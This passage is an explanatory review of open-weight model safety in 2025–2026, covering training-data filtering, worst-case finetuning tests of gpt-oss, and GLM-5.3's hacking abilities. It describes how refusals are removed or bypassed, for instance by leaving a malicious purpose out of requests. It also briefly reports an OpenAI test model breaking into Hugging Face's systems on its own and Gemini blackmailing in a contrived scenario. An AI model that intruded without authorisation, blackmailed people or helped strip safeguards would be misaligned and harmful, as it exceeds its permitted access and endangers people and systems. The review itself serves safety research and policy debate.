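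O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing costs won't stop anyone who can already finetune a model, but they have more hope that the difficulty of obtaining suitable text will. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, even though they are only harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself would be harder to collect, and judging it would take expertise. This is a serious obstacle for novices, whom a knowledgeable model would help most, since people who already have the material and understand it need the model less.

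Leaving out data gives weak protection when that data is easy to get, as it is for some models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which predict missing parts of a protein as a text model predicts missing words. Biologists use them to estimate what a mutation will do, and developers usually release the weights. Some developers have filtered viruses out of the training data as a precaution. For example, Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

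Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As size increased, the models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. Finetuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

The computation needed for recovery rose faster than model size. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) for a model with 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 for one with 3 billion. That is at least 30 times as much computation for a model 20 times as large. If language models follow the same trend, filtering will protect large ones better than O'Brien's experiment suggests, but nobody has shown this at the size of current models.

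Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering has more effect on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical skill. For their largest models, reaching a given level in medicine with the filter would have taken 7,000 times as much computation as without it. That figure measures the filter's effect on pretraining, so it doesn't mean that finetuning would take 7,000 times as much computation.

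### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use dangerous information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This weakness matters more now that many models search the web as they work. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using the supplied text. However, no combination of defences withstood finetuning together with supplied information.

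O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text through a search tool could also read it without the model. That is a fair point about a single paper, but it is less reassuring when the task involves finding and combining many sources. OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk.

Some abilities are also too closely tied to useful ones to filter out. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive security. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to repair, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code and documentation as well as from texts about attacks. In its 2026 statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American AI company Thinking Machines suggests that biology may be easier to filter because much of it consists of specific experimental findings.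 The company adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what its developer removed.

Filtering has worked poorly for preventing bad behaviour, as opposed to removing knowledge. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, then gave the models safety tuning. Certain attacks sometimes worked better on these models than on unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as being rude or agreeing to a harmful request. Facts about a pathogen, by contrast, come from a small set of documents, and a model can't state them without those documents. Rathi and Radford's results fit this distinction, since they could still align their filtered models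 on medical subjects.

Filtering finetuning examples has a similar problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied two odd habits of Google's Gemini, which were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not eliminate the habits, but having a different model write the answers did. Apparently, the model that wrote the training answers passed on the habits through examples that looked unobjectionable.

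To shape a model's tendencies, adding pretraining text may work better than removing it. One proposal is to add documents that show AI systems behaving well, so that the model has good examples to draw on when tuning turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's work on persona features makes this plausible, because it linked misaligned answers to characters in the pretraining text. But such documents would leave the model's abilities intact, and someone could still finetune it to behave differently.

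### Filtering by laboratories, and removable parameters

OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have reported filtering some pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned such filters had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. This omission matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing weights is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

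For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) later compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had kept the full biology datasets. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving the data evidently isn't enough to reduce that ability, which is unsurprising if the remaining half covers most of the same facts. O'Brien's strong filter, by contrast, discarded everything the word list flagged.

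Stricter filtering also removes more good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch and removed more than 8% of the training data, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target subject.

An alternative is to let the model learn the dangerous subject in parameters that the developer can later delete. In gradient routing, a method from 2024, the developer labels some of the training text as dangerous, lets it update only a designated part of the network, and removes that part before release. Dangerous text that the labels miss also tends to update the designated part, a property called absorption. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes work in which this approach remained effective when labels caught only half of the harmful examples, a rate at which ordinary filtering fails.

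The method also produces two models from one training run. A developer could offer the complete version to vetted researchers through its own servers and release the reduced one openly. Like filtering, the method depends on the dangerous subject being separable from useful ones, so it suits virology better than hacking.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Filtering reduces what a model can do, but developers still have to test what capabilities remain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, most developers who published safety tests for open models had tested only the version they released. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated models with their safeguards removed.

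OpenAI therefore made modified versions of gpt-oss-120b, which it did not release. It removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and further finetuning was unlikely to change that. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

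OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, the level in its risk policy at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open models. It compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below High, and with three open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

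On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not show what a modified version could do. The modified version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, but it still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The clearest exception was a new set of troubleshooting questions based on unpublished laboratory methods, where gpt-oss beat the other open models even without modification.

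OpenAI's extra training improved gpt-oss very little in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles by no more than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses more than missing security knowledge. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches.

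OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence inside the company, concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study's weaknesses partly offset one another. OpenAI didn't modify the competing models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI also used a small training dataset and simple agent software, and it didn't test what would happen if an attacker put back the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. A determined attacker's version of gpt-oss could therefore be stronger than the one OpenAI tested.

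### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed an early draft to outside experts, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR lists eight as implemented in its table.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overstated performance and reran it on every model. It also tried harder to improve the model's weakest biological skill. It reported results with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to do a task, and explained more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

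METR wanted a fuller answer than it got on the central question of what would count as High. OpenAI called the judgment "a holistic process" and later said that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether either model was safely below the High threshold.

The review's terms were also narrow. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and wasn't asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR made one material edit as a result, removing a comparison between the draft and the published study, and says its conclusions did not change.

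### How long a release test remains valid

People can do more with a downloaded model as time passes, because they can connect it to better search tools and agent software or finetune it with methods and data that didn't exist at its release. METR describes a possible case that OpenAI's study left out, in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result, giving everyone else a stronger starting point.

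OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is likely to become more reliable as stronger open models appear, but its finding that gpt-oss could not reach High is likely to become less reliable because it depends on the tools of August 2025. Better agent software might reduce several of the failures in cybersecurity, such as poor handling of time limits. Other approaches that OpenAI tried added no more than four percentage points, but they were also limited to what was available then. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That many attempts would be conspicuous on somebody else's live network, but they are feasible for a well-funded attacker who is privately searching public code for flaws, and they become easier to make as computing gets cheaper.

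A developer can leave a margin for such improvements, but nobody knows how large it should be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless calls worst-case tests a necessary step before releasing weights, and asks developers to consider all the modified versions others might make. Retesting after release can at least warn people that an old model has become more dangerous.

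In 2026, Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, using versions trained to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The study of modified versions seems narrower than OpenAI's, since Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the models to be more capable in dangerous fields.

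Thinking Machines justified the release mainly by comparing its model with those already available to download. Wallace and colleagues had warned against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large advance. Thinking Machines says that finding no advance on existing models is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has promised a more detailed framework, including what evidence would stop a release.

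## Open weights near the frontier and the removal of guardrails in 2026

In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately strengthened could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. About a year later, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models. The two sets of simulations differ, so the comparison is rough, but open-weight models clearly improved a great deal at hacking. Removing their refusals had been easy since 2023, but this improvement made it more consequential.

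### The gap between open and closed models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. The best performers have always been closed models, but open-weight models are catching up. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open-weight models of early summer 2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

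The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest need a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The 32-step range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

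AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and a model can stall because of poor long-term planning as well as a lack of hacking skill. The ranges also have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same network, and the most capable American models reached 28.5, so a substantial gap remained in July.

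GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run. One run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Anthropic model. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These two closed models from April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, but in August an open-weight model came close to it on at least one important test.

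### GLM-5.3 and the effect of post-training

Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain came from post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in part of that training, the model practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Such tasks probably suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked.

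KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's own scores for the two models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (general computer work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't, such as give an attacker control of the machine. GLM-5.3 improved only modestly at finding flaws, where its predecessor was already strong, but its score for turning them into exploits more than doubled. Z.ai wrote in the model card that these abilities had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3's score for general computer work rose sixfold, so some of the improvement may come from it being a better agent overall rather than from specific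 knowledge of hacking.

Two months of further work on the same base model produced an ability that GLM-5.2 largely lacked. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which tuning mainly teaches a style of answering. It also suggests that a developer's tests before release may not show what a model could do after further training. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, but a group with enough computing power and suitable training environments might have trained the published weights a good deal further. Few groups could do what Z.ai did, but the weights themselves did not limit the model to roughly its tested score.

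A developer's scores for its own model need checking, which is possible with ExploitBench because several organisations have used it. The benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, close to the 24.4% that Z.ai reported.

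| Model | Weights public | ExploitBench | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | CAISI |

If Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is as accurate as its figure for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 was about three points behind Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April. Companies with closed models had newer ones by then. In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench but narrowly beat both on CyberGym.

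### What CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 could show

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

The findings on safeguards depend heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, much as Souly and colleagues found with other models. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore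 get help by leaving the malicious purpose out of the request.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, not whether they were correct. In tests of agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in an email or document are meant to divert a model from its task, none of 31 public attacks succeeded. The DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025 were much easier to divert, so Z.ai evidently put some effort into security.

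These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, including specialised filters, because customers receive them that way, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The results show what each product allows, but the American models' refusal training might look weaker without the filters.

CAISI used only prompts and did not test any version with the refusals removed, so it calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily people can misuse the model. How far a modified copy would exceed that bound depends on the task. GLM-5.2 refused no requests to build exploits, so removing its refusals could hardly make it comply more often. The released model did refuse many openly malicious requests and biology questions that a modified copy might answer.

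### GLM-5.3 tested by a competitor and by others

According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, CAISI's 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities described the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own study, which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of Anthropic's Claude models. They concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards and had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors.

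Anthropic had an interest in finding that GLM-5.3 was both dangerous and poorly protected, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and had justified holding back Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. The comparison with Claude is also between weights that anyone can run and a hosted service with Anthropic's filters around it.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists Anthropic's capability figures, which are more persuasive because Z.ai's support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six in 410 could easily be chance. (The percentages are much lower than in the table above because Anthropic counted only complete exploits.) In a separate set of 100 tasks that required full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in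 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as GLM-5.3 crossing a threshold, but four successful tasks are weak evidence for that.

In a trial that more closely resembled real work, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

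Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit from a high score, which advertises Z.ai's model and supports Anthropic's warnings, so outside tests matter. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as reported on 9 November in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but "at least once" is a generous measure, and GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at the other ten scenarios. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a nuisance to attackers and a danger to ordinary users.

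Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 after removing its safety restrictions, and the model complied with every harmful request in that set. Prompt-based tests had already produced compliance rates of 64% to 100%, so removing the restrictions mainly made compliance reliable. Vonk puts the cost of removal at about $1,200, which an individual could still afford, compared with under $200 for the much smaller Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

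### Models with their refusals removed

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download a modified copy instead of paying to remove them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that somebody had removed their safeguards. That is equivalent to about 0.35% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues mapped on the site in 2025.

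The figure is a count of labels, so it could overstate or understate how many different models comply with harmful requests. Makers often publish the same modified model in several sizes and file formats, which raises the count, but it leaves out models from people who weakened refusals by accident or who want to avoid attention. A label also doesn't prove that the removal worked. The creator of one modified model said it still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

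Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed can do these things even if it was not designed to, just as a base model can. Whether the policy forbids a model therefore depends on what it was designed for, which Hugging Face has to judge mostly from the model's name and description.

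In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose creator had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. It left up the same creator's other modified models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions, as well as models that other creators advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one and left the others, but the company did not answer. He thinks the question has become more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

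If the host enforced its policy only by reading model descriptions, creators could keep their models online by writing blander descriptions. Testing the models' behavior would be harder to evade, but it wouldn't establish their purpose, because a model intended for defensive security work may behave identically to one intended for attacks.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal removing safeguards is different from a large site offering the result to everyone. That seems right, since a takedown at least stops people who would not have looked elsewhere. The developer of one removal tool argued that a model without refusals is just an "answering machine" and isn't inherently criminal. Arditi, whose team found that a single direction controls refusal in many models, said he felt torn.

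Models without refusals have legitimate uses. Dombrowski's team and OpenAI both needed them to measure what safety training concealed, and novelists and security engineers have long complained about false refusals. But these users don't need thousands of public copies with no record of who downloads them. Requiring people to accept conditions, as that creator did, is a small step towards such a record, though it does little if nobody checks what they say about themselves.

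### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights when it announced the model, saying it needed two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. This is called staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason for delaying the release of its weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

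Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are system-level safeguards, so only the trained refusals came with the download. In tests a month later, Anthropic found these refusals easy to get past. Two weeks was also very little time to solve a problem that researchers had worked on for years.

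The delay makes more sense as a head start for defenders. Z.ai's partners could use those two weeks to look for flaws with a tool attackers didn't yet have. But two weeks adds little to AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months, and a company that learns of a flaw still has to write a fix and get its customers to install it. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos Preview, and says that trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through its restricted-access programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of building exploits.

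Published accounts of GLM-5.3's licence disagree. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai used the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while KIberblick says that the licence is not MIT. A licence that forbade attacks could give Hugging Face a clear reason to remove derivatives that breached it, and honest companies would have to follow it, though it would not deter someone already planning a crime. Laufer and colleagues found that makers of derivatives often replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, which suggests that a ban on attacks would need active enforcement.

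KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, nearly three times what gpt-oss-120b needs. That is too much for ordinary home computers, but anyone who can rent several processors by the hour can still run the model, and the memory required tends to fall as intermediaries publish smaller versions.

### The law on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Somebody who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give a test based on computation. If $C_{\text{original}}$ is the computation that went into training the original model and $C_{\text{modification}}$ is the computation used to change it, the modifier becomes a provider when

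$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

Even then, the duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the fixed thresholds the Commission uses to classify models.

Almost no finetuning comes near this threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining its base model. The finetuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to teach filtered models about biological threats took about 1/1,800 of the computation of the original training, and would have had to be about 600 times as large to reach the threshold. Removing refusals takes very little computation, so a person who strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result stays far below the threshold, while a company that uses a lot of computation to make a model better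 at translation might one day cross it.

The test is sensible for its likely purpose, which is to spare thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large ones. But it measures effort, and evidence since 2023 shows that effort is a poor guide to how much a model's safety changes. A rule meant to cover guardrail removal would need a different trigger, such as a large drop in refusals or the maker's own claim to have removed the guardrails. Criminal law may still apply to what people do with a model, whatever its status under the AI Act.

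The United States had no federal law of this kind by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. This timing is crucial for open weights, because a regulator can't effectively block a model once its weights are public. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. American rules would be easier to enforce against American developers and hosting sites than against a company in Beijing.

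### Should developers release such weights?

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and the argument against release starts there. Z.ai itself acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. AISI concludes that openly releasing highly capable models therefore creates a persistent risk of misuse.

This permanence is also one reason honest users want open weights. AISI lists the benefits as private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, says the same property makes GLM-5.3 worrying. Because a release can't be undone, a mistaken one does more harm, but that doesn't make every release a mistake.

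#### Marginal risk

The danger of an open-weight release has to be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this the standard framing in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to specify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Most studies at the time had done only part of this. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used a similar comparison and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

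In June 2026, it was easy to argue that the marginal risk was small. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers without advanced models could already find many of the bugs those models were finding. The security company Aisle said its own AI system did better than Mythos in several tests. Criminals could also use closed models through stolen or resold accounts.

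By contrast, Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task. A private model helps with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to extending access across it, and its users can supervise several agents without a company watching. On this view, asking whether an expert could have found the same bug is misleading, because a model isn't limited by the scarcity of expert time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) similarly reports security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 would make hacking abilities much cheaper and easier to get.

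Saxe's point seems the stronger one for ordinary crime, where volume matters more than skill. It is less clear that it holds for attacks on well-defended targets, because the simulated networks in which these models succeed have no defenders.

The answer also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their open releases partly by finding little advance on existing open models. GLM-5.3 could not have passed that test in exploit development, where it scored 54.4%, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 a month earlier. It was close to a model that Anthropic had refused to release. But anyone who publishes a similar model now can point to GLM-5.3 and truthfully say that their own adds little. As Wallace and colleagues had warned, marginal risk is a poor way to judge a series of releases, even though it is fair for a single one.

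Some people conclude that the series can't be stopped. A writer for Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare, mainly by improving security, for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. That advice is good whether or not the prediction is right. The prediction depends on some developer always being willing to publish, and so far one has been. Delaying a release still has some value, because it leaves more time to improve security.

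#### Benefit to defenders

Z.ai's main argument for release was that defenders need the same tools as attackers. By the company's own count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. People have to check such findings, and that can be most of the work. In a result that noze cites from the CyberGym paper, manual sorting reduced 759 crashes to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

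In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation, but the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

Someone using a model to investigate an attack has to show it malicious commands and ask what they do, which can look much like planning an attack. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse technical exploit work that came without a malicious purpose, which may explain why it was useful here. CAISI counted this leniency as a weakness in the model's safeguards, but it was probably an advantage to Hugging Face. Open weights also let a company analyse sensitive evidence without sending it to anyone else.

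This single case doesn't show how many defenders need open weights in particular. Hugging Face did not need a model with its refusals removed, because the released version complied with enough of its requests. A closed company could also have met the need by approving security teams in advance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes for this. These programmes help only those who have already registered, and small organisations tend to discover during an attack that they need access. An open model therefore helps small organisations most, unless they are also the least able to run it.

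The same ability also helps attackers and defenders unequally. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so a defender has to fix them all. But a software company can scan its own code before publishing it, with full knowledge of how it works. This may favour defenders over several years. In the first months after a model's release, the ability more likely favours attackers, because old, unpatched software is still common.

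### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

If GLM-5.3 had greatly increased the danger, the effects might have appeared soon after August. In October, Lambert pointed out that few serious attacks had been publicly tied to it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had warned on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, but nothing on the scale such warnings suggest happened in the first weeks.

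The observation is fair, but it is weak evidence of safety. A company that hosts a model can see its customers' requests and report when criminals use it. Nobody sees what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and investigators who find a working exploit usually can't tell which model wrote it, so few attacks would be publicly tied to the model even if it had contributed to many. October was also early, since attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims often take months to notice an attack.

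On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the report makes it much harder to argue that open models contribute nothing to real attacks.

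It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Other capable open models were available, the resold access would have existed without any of them, and better agent software would have helped attackers whichever model they used. It also doesn't show that attackers needed to remove refusals, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 already rarely refused technical work. Comparing attacks by model would help answer these questions, but it would require evidence from seized computers or from attackers' own mistakes.

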